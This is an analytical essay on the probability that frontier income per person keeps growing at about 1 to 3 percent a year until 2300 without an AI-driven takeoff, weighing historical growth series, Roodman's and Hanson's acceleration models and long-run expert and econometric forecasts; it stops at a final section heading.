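# The probability that growth continues at historical rates for centuries, without an AI takeoff

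## What a future without a takeoff means

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that people produce. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for roughly 150 years, and economists who project growth to the end of this century commonly extend that pace. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect much faster growth. *The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), traces their idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The economy might then grow far faster than it ever has, an acceleration usually called a takeoff.

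Another three centuries of growth at about 2 percent a year would be remarkable, so a future without an AI takeoff is a substantive prediction, even if it can sound like the absence of one. Defining exactly what would count as such a future takes some care.

### The claim and how it could fail

In the no-takeoff future, frontier income per person keeps growing at about 1 to 3 percent a year until at least 2300, with no lasting jump or halt. The frontier is the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. Poorer countries can grow much faster for decades by adopting methods that richer ones already use, so their rapid growth is weak evidence about the pace of new technology.

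The top of the band, 3 percent a year, is roughly the limit of past experience. Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, point out in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* that trend growth per person in the leading economy has never passed that rate, even with the arrival of steam, electricity, modern medicine and the internet. The bottom, 1 percent, is more of a convention. It is half the usual pace, and growth much below it is close to stagnation. The claim concerns long-run growth, so five years at 5 percent or a depression that ended would not refute it, but a generation at 6 percent or at zero would.

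The year 2300 is far enough away to justify the word "centuries", but much too soon for physical limits to determine whether growth can continue. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that 2 percent annual growth would take about 8,200 years to produce an economy with more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. The claim could be disproved early, for example if growth jumped to 25 percent in the 2040s and stayed there, but it can't be confirmed before 2300.

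### World output and output per person

The obvious alternative measure is gross world product, the world economy's total annual output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson notes that many economists split growth in gross world product into growth of output per person at the frontier, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. Only frontier growth closely follows new technology.

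Whether twentieth-century growth falls within a band of 1 to 3 percent a year depends on the measure. By Bostrom's figures, gross world product rose by some 3,700 percent (38-fold) over the century, or about 3.7 percent a year, which is above the band. World output per person rose by some 860 percent (a bit under tenfold), or about 2.3 percent a year, which is within it. The two rates differ because the population roughly quadrupled.

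The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that in the 2200s output per person grows by 2 percent a year everywhere while the world's population shrinks by 2 percent a year. Gross world product is then flat, and anyone watching only the total would report stagnation, although incomes double every 35 years. A takeoff that began in one rich country would raise the frontier figure at once but would be easy to miss in the world total at first. If that country made 5 percent of world output and grew by 30 percent in a year, it would add only 1.5 percentage points to world growth.

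### Ability and economic effect

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition closely follows the wording in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021). Transformative AI is AI that raises the growth rate of world output about tenfold, to 20 to 30 percent a year, a definition Davidson takes from a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Explosive growth is growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year.

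AGI is an ability, and researchers could in principle establish it by testing. Transformative AI is an effect. Statisticians would find it in the national accounts, after the fact, and it depends on a good deal besides the software: how quickly firms adopt it, what the law permits, whether the rest of production can keep up. Ramani and Wang choose the definition by effect for a practical reason. Any test covers tasks that somebody thought to list beforehand, and useful work may depend on tasks that nobody listed. (Their choice has a cost. An AI that changed daily life a great deal but added little to measured output would not qualify.)

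The two kinds of definition can lead to very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large expert survey with a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The first depends on what machines are able to do, while the second, on the report's reading, also requires employers to put them to work.

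Growth can also be well above the band and still fall far short of transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked respondents to imagine very rapid AI progress, with robots and software outdoing people at much of their work, and to forecast the American economy in that world. The AI experts forecast growth of 5.3 percent a year for 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. That is well above the band even after allowing for population growth, but far below 20 percent. The probability of the no-takeoff future is therefore not one minus the probability of transformative AI, because the remainder also includes futures like this one, as well as stagnation and collapse.

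### Three routes to the outcome

The simplest route to a future without a takeoff is that AGI arrives after 2300 or never. Bostrom's discussion of technology in general suggests what could cause each outcome. A long series of steps, each feasible by itself, would only delay AGI. Preventing it permanently would take a worse obstacle, such as a system so complex and so intolerant of error that engineers could neither build it by trial and error nor test its parts separately. Bostrom also proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is true and AGI is possible, AGI will eventually arrive unless research effectively stops. The conjecture sets no date, however, so AGI could still arrive too late to cause a takeoff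 before 2300.

In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, within a range of 5 to 35 percent. He deliberately used very little information, essentially the effort that had gone into AI since 1956 and the fact that it had not yet produced AGI. The central estimate included an initial 10 percent probability that AGI is impossible. He meant it as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of other evidence.

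Growth could also stay in the band even if people build AGI. AI would then join steam and electricity among the inventions that kept the old trend going. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute study forecast something close to this in the same scenario of very rapid progress, with American growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2050. That figure is for total output, so growth per person would be lower, around the top of the band.

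In the last route, people could build AGI but deliberately choose not to. Bostrom calls this relinquishment and thinks it would require enough people to become unwilling to continue development. He also thinks the decision would have to bind every country and underground group, and later generations would have to uphold it. The means of enforcing it, such as surveillance of the entire planet, must not itself transform the human condition. Bostrom had tens of thousands of years in mind, far longer than this claim requires. A ban until 2300 would have to hold for up to 274 years, which is still longer than the United States has existed. It would also have to spare most other technology, since a general halt to research would push growth below the band.

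The routes are worth keeping apart because different evidence bears on each. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI is ten years away has reason to reject the route in which AGI arrives late, but has learned very little about whether growth would jump afterwards or whether governments would let it.

### Stagnation, collapse and Bostrom's four families

Stagnation is a lasting fall of frontier growth to near zero, and collapse is a lasting loss of much of the world's output or population. Both lack a takeoff, but they differ from the no-takeoff future considered here, in which growth continues at historical rates for centuries. Davidson's "standard story", his label for forecasts that extend the recent past, includes both a marked slowdown by 2100 and a rise to 4 percent a year, so two people could accept it and still disagree about the no-takeoff future. Davidson found stagnation highly plausible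 because ideas seem to be getting harder to find and slower population growth is likely to slow growth in the number of people looking for them.

Bostrom sorts the very long run into four families of futures:

- Extinction, in which humanity dies out with nothing meaningful to replace it.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers over and over. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced society and never quite strong enough to finish the species, and Bostrom doubts that such a balance would last.
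- Plateau, in which technology levels off, either near the present level or after a further rise.
- Posthumanity, a condition radically unlike the present one. His examples include a population above a trillion and a life expectancy above 500 years. People might reach it abruptly or by slow, gradual growth.

The no-takeoff future could fall into more than one of these families, because they describe where humanity ends up, while "no takeoff" describes how fast growth is up to a given date. It could be the start of a slow climb to posthumanity, or equally the rise before a plateau or before a catastrophe in 2400.

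Bostrom calls stasis near the present level implausible, since it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition at a time of exceptionally rapid change. This seems a good argument against stagnation starting now, but it has little force against 2 percent growth until 2300, which would itself be rapid change by the standards of any period before the Industrial Revolution.

Growth can continue for centuries only if humanity also avoids catastrophe. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent. Bostrom cautions against taking such figures at face value, because scholars who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

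### What the growth rates add up to

If output per person grows at a rate g each year, it multiplies by (1 + g)^274 over the 274 years from 2026 to 2300.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple by 2100 | Multiple by 2200 | Multiple by 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 years | 2.1 | 5.6 | 15 |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 4.3 | 31 | 227 |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 8.9 | 171 | 3,300 |

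Small differences in annual growth compound into large differences in income. By the end of the period, an income of $50,000 becomes about $760,000 at 1 percent growth, $11 million at 2 percent and $165 million at 3 percent, all in today's prices. The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest. Even at 1 percent, income would grow proportionally more than the average person's did over the whole twentieth century.

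So even slow growth transforms life, and a society 227 times as rich might well pass one of Bostrom's tests for posthumanity without any takeoff. A takeoff would give people less time to adjust. A 227-fold rise takes about 21 years at 30 percent annual growth, compared with about nine generations at 2 percent.

### Who expects it and who does not

Economists are prominent among those who take this outcome seriously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) translates a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu into world growth of 2.19 percent a year, against a trend of 2.07. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Ramani and Wang do not rule out an acceleration, but they think the long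 record of growth below 3 percent should be the baseline and that only strong evidence should move anyone far from it. None of them was forecasting as far ahead as the twenty-third century.

Karnofsky makes the clearest case against expecting steady growth, which he calls the "Business As Usual" view. He regards the present pace as a brief and unstable episode that will end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. Cotra's draft put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent, which leaves about 20 percent for all other outcomes, including a takeoff after 2100.

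Davidson is between the camps. He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible, but when he reviewed the theories of growth, he found no convincing argument for the outcome in the middle, growth that continues at a constant rate.

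## What the record of past growth shows

American output per person has grown at close to 2 percent a year since 1870, and extending that trend gives a future without a takeoff. But world output, which scholars have estimated as far back as 10,000 BCE, grew faster and faster over most of that time. If that acceleration is extended, a takeoff occurs within decades.

### The two series

American output per person since 1870 comes very close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. A straight line on this scale means a constant growth rate. Output fell well below the line in the Great Depression and recovered during the Second World War. Over the whole period, it rose about twentyfold.

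Growth looks less steady over shorter periods and in other countries. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), a think-tank article, American output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown by only 1.6 percent a year since. Davidson notes that the long-run trend is less striking in England and Western Europe. The United States is the usual example partly because its economy did so well, so its record may make frontier growth look steadier than it was.

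The series for world output is much longer but much less reliable. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), another Open Philanthropy study, starts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices. That figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each a year, an estimate of subsistence income. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so estimating world output before then mostly means estimating population. Many researchers use the population figures of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that they had occasionally guessed.

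World output had reached $73.6 trillion by 2019. Annual growth in this series first passed 0.03 percent in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades.

Errors matter far more in ancient figures than in modern ones. If American output per person in 1870 was 50 percent higher than the estimate, average growth since then would be about 0.27 percentage points lower, which still leaves roughly 1.7 percent a year. The same error in world population for the year 1 would change average growth over the next 1,500 years by only 0.027 points, but that is nearly as large as the growth rate in 5000 BCE.

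The two series also measure different things. Before 1800, growth in world output was mostly population growth. Income per person hardly grew for most of history. Its growth then accelerated sharply in the leading countries, but that acceleration may have happened only once.

### Inventions that left the trend unchanged

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the main argument for trusting the steady series. Long-run American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Economists call the broadest of these inventions general-purpose technologies because they are used throughout the economy. Electricity, for example, had transformed factories and cities fifty years after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s.

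Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper, quotes the further point that many of these inventions automated part of research itself, for example through better scientific instruments, and growth still did not speed up. This makes the argument harder to dismiss. Computing is the most striking case, since a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone who foresaw this in 1970 might well have forecast an unrecognisable economy.

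This history may mean that single inventions, however large, matter little to the long-run growth rate. The blog raises another possibility, that the economy needed this whole extraordinary run of inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent, in which case AI might be the next one. But big inventions would then have had to arrive at about the right pace to offset a slowdown for 150 years, and the growth record alone can't explain why they would have.

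Syverson (2026), by contrast, writes that past general-purpose technologies did speed up productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast these technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. The effects of general-purpose technologies last longer because they lead to many further inventions.

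These accounts conflict with Jones less than they seem to. If growth runs one percentage point faster for ten years, income ends up about 10 percent higher, which is barely visible on a graph of a twentyfold rise.

A greater weakness is that the argument relies on perhaps half a dozen technologies, none of which could do most of what a worker does. The same argument would also have been wrong in 1750. An observer then could have noted that the printing press and the ocean-going ship had left most people near subsistence, and concluded that inventions don't make incomes grow faster. Jones himself thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

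### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

Roodman looked for a single rule that could describe world output over the whole 12,000 years. Let Y be world output and g its growth rate. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he gives the core of his model as

g = s × Y^B

where s and B are constants that he estimates from the data. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by about 3.5. The usual explanation is a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

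Any value of B above zero has a strange consequence. Solving the equation gives

g = 1 / (B × (T − t))

where t is the current year and T is a year in which output becomes infinite. Roodman's best fit puts T at 2047. With B at 0.55, growth would reach 30 percent a year about six years before that, around 2041.

Roodman's full model adds random shocks to represent events like the Black Death, and he used it to simulate 10,000 possible futures from 2019 onwards. Davidson reports a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That last figure is not credible, because it depends on the equation being correct. Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about whether the model's structure is right.

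Roodman accepts that infinite output is impossible, and takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, output collapses instead of exploding. Neither version settles into steady growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), which presents the latest version, still gives a median year of 2047 for the explosion. Roodman contrasts this with a more conventional forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up.

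Curves of this kind have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to one to two thousand years of population figures and predicted, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and then fell by half. A similar curve that the economist Robin Hanson fitted to world output reached infinity in 2004.

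### Isolated regions and growth modes

Some evidence for the feedback loop doesn't depend on fitting a curve to world output. In a 1993 paper that Davidson discusses, the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have ended up with better technology. Kremer found that the regions' order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. A random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly.

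However, the test has only five cases, and the regions differed in other ways. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which might by itself explain why Australia lagged. The test supports the idea that population mattered to technology before 1500, but it doesn't show when a future acceleration would happen.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the same long history as a series of separate periods, which he calls growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually determines how fast the whole grows. His preferred version has the following three modes.

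| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The late date for industry reflects a slow transition, in which farming and industry helped each other to grow. Hanson then assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones, so the next mode would double output every one to three weeks. Its estimated date depends on how one compares the modes. Measuring how much output grew because of each mode gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. Counting the doublings of each mode while it was dominant gave 2067 and 2075.

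Hanson later gave a simpler version in a popular article, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. He counted nine doublings under hunting, seven and a half under farming, and already more than nine under industry. He expected a new growth mode within about seven more doublings, or seventy years. Econlib's *Nonlinear Think* (2004) quotes the growth rate he had in mind, a doubling of wealth every seven to sixteen days.

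Hanson tested his method by refitting his models to the data up to 1900. A version with four modes predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry at 2060. He concluded that dates are less reliable than growth rates.

Growth since then is evidence against both. If industry doubled every 6.3 years, world growth should by now be rising towards 11 percent a year, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. At that pace, seven more doublings would take 133 years instead of 70, which would move Hanson's next mode from the 2070s to the 2130s, still well before 2300. The larger problem is that he had only two or three earlier transitions from which to estimate the date of the next.

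### One slow step or continuous acceleration

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its simulations with what happened next. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The industrial revolution was therefore more sudden than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Davidson finds that world growth has been slower than the model predicts since 1960, and that growth per person at the frontier has been slower than it predicts since 1900.

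The formula above gives world growth of about 6.5 percent for 2019, but growth averaged 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. Davidson thinks the gap arose because the feedback loop broke after about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. If he is right, the model may still hold for earlier centuries, but it can't predict growth in this one unless something restores the loop.

Garfinkel doubts the account of earlier centuries too. He examined several sets of estimates, including archaeological ones that economists had not analysed before, and found very little support for the idea that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and the best-grounded data were slightly at odds with the theory. Growth clearly rose in the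 centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend thousands of years old.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that discarding the bad data should make people less certain but shouldn't move them towards believing in a single transition. In the record since 1500, which Garfinkel trusts most, the growth rate kept rising for centuries. That fits poorly with a few periods of constant growth. Christiano also objected that a theory with several separate periods has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

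Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer's theory implies, even though any B above zero is enough for explosive growth. But he conceded that it is quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and he puts significant weight on those episodes all being in the past. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky still considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration.

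Data from 1500 to 1900 can't settle this dispute, because one slow step up and a continuous acceleration look much the same while growth is rising. The two patterns differ before 1500, when the data are poor, and after 1900, when the data are good and growth at the frontier stopped accelerating. A commenter on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* points out that world output has doubled three times since 1965, yet annual growth has fallen from about 6 percent to about 3.5. The commenter thinks such a fall is unprecedented and that peak growth may be in the past. But slower population growth accounts for about one percentage point of the fall, and that part doesn't reflect slower growth in income per person.

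The recent record therefore fits Garfinkel's slow step better than an unbroken acceleration. This makes Roodman's date of 2047 hard to rely on, but it doesn't rule out another step.

### What to conclude without a theory of growth

Davidson describes two alternatives to the standard story, which extends the steady series. In the explosive growth story, world output keeps accelerating and growth becomes explosive by 2100. The ignorance story is for people who don't trust any explanation of either pattern. They know that growth has risen greatly in the past but not why, so they shouldn't rule out another rise or confidently expect one.

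Before considering any theory, Davidson would put some weight on both series. For the near future he gives more weight to the steady one, because its data are recent and better. The longer the forecast, the more weight he gives to the long series. A forecast for 2040 covers less than a tenth of the time the steady trend has already lasted, while one for 2300 covers almost twice that time. Over spans of several centuries, growth has changed drastically at least once.

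A crude calculation, based only on how long steady growth has lasted, shows how quickly confidence in its continuing should fall. Suppose the steady period began in 1870 and 2026 is equally likely to fall at any point in it. The chance that it lasts at least N more years is then 156 / (156 + N). This gives an 87 percent chance that it lasts until 2050, 68 percent until 2100 and 36 percent until 2300. The remaining 64 percent is the chance that it ends before 2300, whether through stagnation, collapse or a takeoff.

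The chance of another step up in growth, estimated from the long series, depends heavily on whether one counts years or doublings of the economy. If farming and industry were two steps that came at random in about 12,000 years, the chance of another before 2300 is about 5 percent. In Hanson's method, a step instead comes after the economy has doubled a certain number of times. Growth of 2 percent per person until 2300 would add almost eight doublings even with a constant population. The industrial era would then have gone through at least 17, about twice as many as the hunting or farming era, so by that count a new step would be overdue.

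The record doesn't show which count is right. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises against using Roodman's model to predict when transformative AI will arrive, but describes it as useful for countering the claim that such a change would have no precedent. Davidson makes a similar point about growth that rises in steps. Anyone who wants to rule out another step has to explain why growth rose in steps before but can't again.

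## Statistical and expert forecasts of growth to 2100 and 2300

Few researchers have put probabilities on growth over a century or more, and most who have were working on climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that estimating the damage from a ton of it requires some idea of how rich people will be in 2200 or 2300. According to *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), the US government's working group used to take five growth scenarios that ended in 2100, treat them as equally likely, and assume that output growth and population growth would each fall in a straight line to zero in 2300.

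Under that assumption, growth in output per person of 2 percent a year in 2100 would fall below 1 percent soon after 2200. The official projection therefore ruled out centuries of growth at historical rates by assumption. In 2017, a National Academies panel pointed out that the working group had given no reason for its choice, and recommended combining statistical models with formal surveys of experts.

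### A model of 113 countries

*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson 2019) forecasts output per person from the records of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. These countries held 97 percent of the world's population in 2017, but no more than 52 of them have figures for any year before 1950. The model extends a method that *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson 2016) applied to American growth over periods of 10 to 75 years. It leaves out recessions and other movements shorter than about 15 years, which reduces a country's 118 annual figures to 17 numbers that describe its long-run path.

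The central equation is

y = f + c

where y is the logarithm of a country's output per person, f is a frontier factor common to all countries, and c is the country's own deviation from it. For the past, f closely follows average output per person in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Its trend growth rate can drift up or down for decades, but always tends to return to a fixed long-run mean. Deviations also fade, at very different speeds. The median estimate of their half-life is 70 years for Liberia, 185 for Singapore and 413 for the United States.

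The common factor keeps the forecasts for different countries consistent with one another. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own record alone, they projected that South Korea would be more than six times as rich as the United States after a century.

The full model gives median frontier growth of 1.9 percent a year over the next 100 years, with a 67 percent interval from 0.9 to 2.7 percent. Income would rise about 2.5-fold in a century at the bottom of that interval and about 14-fold at the top. A normal curve fitted roughly to these figures puts about 70 percent of the probability between 1 and 3 percent, about 20 percent below that range and about 10 percent above it.

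The width of the interval depends heavily on how far trend growth tends to drift from its mean, and the data provide almost no information about that. In a Bayesian model like this one, researchers start with assumed probabilities for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and revise them using the data. The 118 years of data left the prior for the size of the drift almost unchanged. This is unsurprising because the model also assumes that a spell of unusually fast or slow growth takes about a century to fade by half, and the data cover little more than one such period. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that others might choose a different prior, and show how doing so would affect the results.

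| Assumed size of drift | 17th percentile | Median | 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main assumption | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Main assumption | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 times the main assumption | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

*Average frontier growth over 100 years, percent a year.*

More drift also lowers the median, because more of the recent slowdown then counts as a lasting change in the trend. OECD growth per person fell from 2.9 percent a year in 1961–1990 to 1.4 percent in 1991–2017.

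Müller and colleagues tested the model over periods of only 20 to 40 years, by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and forecasting the years that followed. Frontier growth was below the median in all six forecasts, though never below the 20th percentile. Because the forecast periods overlap, the six misses are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. The 1977 forecasts of countries' deviations from the frontier were clearly too optimistic, with about half of the outcomes in the lowest quarter of the predicted range, but the 1987 and 1997 forecasts did reasonably well.

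### The 2018 survey of economists

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of economists with a statistical analysis of long-run trends. It reports median growth in world output per person of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. (A university press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), gives the median as 2.03 percent.) Both methods showed much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed.

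If the distribution is normal, growth has a 63 percent chance of averaging between 1 and 3 percent. That is close to the figure from the 113-country model, although the 63 percent figure is for the whole world, where catch-up by poorer countries adds to growth.

The experts behind this average disagreed considerably. Slides from an early stage of the survey, the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), show the answers of the first 11 respondents. Nine gave central estimates between 1.5 and 2.7 percent, one gave 0.6 percent, and another gave 4.3 percent. Their confidence varied even more. One respondent's answers imply 95 percent certainty that growth over 90 years would average between 2.0 and 2.7 percent, which is hard to justify when average growth in rich countries has halved from one 30-year period to the next.

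The survey contains almost no information about a takeoff. According to the slides, respondents gave their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, and the researchers fitted a normal curve to the answers, so the probabilities beyond the 90th percentile come from the shape of the curve. If the world grew by 2 percent a year until 2080 and then by 25 percent a year until 2100, average growth from 2010 would be 6.7 percent, which has a probability of about 1 in 70,000 under the normal curve. But an economist who thought a takeoff had an 8 percent chance could have given the same five answers as one who thought it impossible.

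Davidson also objects that the respondents saw neither the longer growth record nor a mechanism that could make growth accelerate. The slides support the first point, since the historical data they show to respondents cover only 1900 to 2000. The slides also give a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for average growth per century from 1000 to 2000, compared with 1.1 in the experts' forecasts for the next 90 years.

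### The Resources for the Future survey

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, ran the only one of these surveys that extends to 2300. In 2019 and 2020, its researchers interviewed ten growth economists separately, for about two hours each. Besides Charles Jones and Daron Acemoglu, the panel included Robert Gordon, who is pessimistic about how much new technology will add to growth, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who is more optimistic. Each economist estimated the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of OECD output per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, leaving out the effects of further climate change and new climate policy.

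The researchers also tested how well the economists judged their own uncertainty. They asked 11 questions with known answers and checked whether the true values fell within the economists' ranges about as often as they should. According to the online appendix by Rennert and colleagues, nine of the ten economists took this test and six passed, which was better than in 49 earlier studies, where about three-quarters of the experts had failed. The researchers then gave more weight to economists whose ranges were accurate and narrow, and no weight to those who had failed.

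It is much less clear that passing this test makes someone a good forecaster of the year 2300. The questions covered topics like China's growth since 1980, the cost of starting a business in poor countries and how long it takes to enforce a contract. They test whether economists know the limits of their knowledge about the recent past, and nobody can yet test that skill on forecasts for 280 years ahead.

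Most of the economists' median forecasts were below the growth rate of the past hundred years. Their combined forecast had a lower median and a narrower range than the 113-country model at all four dates. For average growth to 2300, the 1st percentile was −0.6 percent a year and the 99th was +4.4 percent. The experts most often gave climate change as the main cause of low growth, followed by war, natural catastrophes and health crises, and rapid technological progress as the main cause of high growth.

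Here, unlike in the 2018 survey, the experts chose the extreme percentiles themselves, so the low upper limit reflects their judgement much more than the shape of a fitted curve. Growth of 4.4 percent a year from 2020 to 2300 would multiply income about 170,000-fold. If income grew by 2 percent a year until 2200 and by 25 percent a year after that, it would pass that level less than 40 years later. Any such takeoff that began before about 2260 would pass it by 2300, provided that the faster growth lasted. The combined forecast therefore gives all these takeoffs together a probability of no more than about 1 percent.

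That figure is weighted across the panel, so one expert could have disagreed without changing it much. One of the six experts who passed the test had a weight of only 2.8 percent, and could have put a 30 percent chance on a takeoff while raising the combined probability by less than one percentage point.

### What the researchers removed

Rennert and colleagues used the survey to adjust the 113-country model, and several of their choices matter more for this question than for climate policy.

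They dropped one expert's answers because these included events that would end civilisation worldwide, which were outside the survey's scope and would have pulled the combined distribution towards extreme values. This is defensible in a study of what climate change would cost a surviving economy. But collapse is one of the main alternatives to continued growth, so the final figures understate the chance of low growth when used to estimate the probability of the no-takeoff future.

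Rennert and colleagues also cut off the model's most extreme results. For each length of time, they set limits from the fastest and slowest growth any country had recorded, or from the experts' extreme percentiles where those were wider. For growth to 2300, the limits were −0.88 and +5.1 percent a year. The cut affected less than 1 percent of the results at each end, so it hardly changed the forecast. They considered growth above 5 percent implausible partly because no country in their data had sustained even 3 percent for a century, but that reasoning, like the argument from past inventions, would have given the wrong answer in 1750.

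Finally, the researchers combined the two sources by changing the probabilities of 2,000 growth paths that the model had already produced. The experts' views had no weight in 2030 and full weight from 2200 onwards. This method couldn't add new paths, so even if every expert had predicted a takeoff, the projections would have included one only if the model had already generated it. The model could hardly do so, because it assumes that frontier growth tends to return to a fixed mean.

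The model therefore assumes that there is no takeoff. Its results are more useful for the narrower question of how likely growth is to stay near its historical rate if it continues to behave as it did in the twentieth century. That outcome is less certain than the median of 1.9 percent suggests, because the model assigns about a 30 percent probability to growth outside 1 to 3 percent over the next century, most of it below 1 percent.

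Growth is also less likely to stay in the band than to average a rate within it. A century at 4 percent followed by a century of stagnation averages about 2 percent a year, but it isn't steady growth. Under the model's central estimates, the trend growth rate has only about a 60 percent chance of being between 1 and 3 percent at any given date in the distant future. The chance that it stays in that range until 2300 must be lower. So even someone who is certain that AI will never cause a takeoff should be far from certain that growth will continue at historical rates for centuries.

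### How much AI the forecasts include

When Christensen and colleagues published their survey, few forecasters expected AI to change the trend. The World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* (2018) describes most economic forecasters as having "largely shrugged off" recent advances such as DeepMind's self-taught chess program. The Resources for the Future interviews took place at least two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the experts considered rapid technological progress without having seen what AI systems have since learned to do. Researchers still use the projections from these interviews, for example in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, so some of the main estimates of climate damage depend on ten economists' views on growth from 2019 and 2020.

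More recent official forecasts are close to the old trend or below it. In early 2026, government agencies and private forecasters typically expected American output to grow by 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Growth per person would be somewhat lower, in the bottom half of the band. These figures are below the 2.5 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute study, which suggests that the standard forecasts include at most a small boost from AI. They are weak evidence that AI won't raise growth, because the forecasters may simply have extended the existing trend.

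## Whether steady growth could last for centuries

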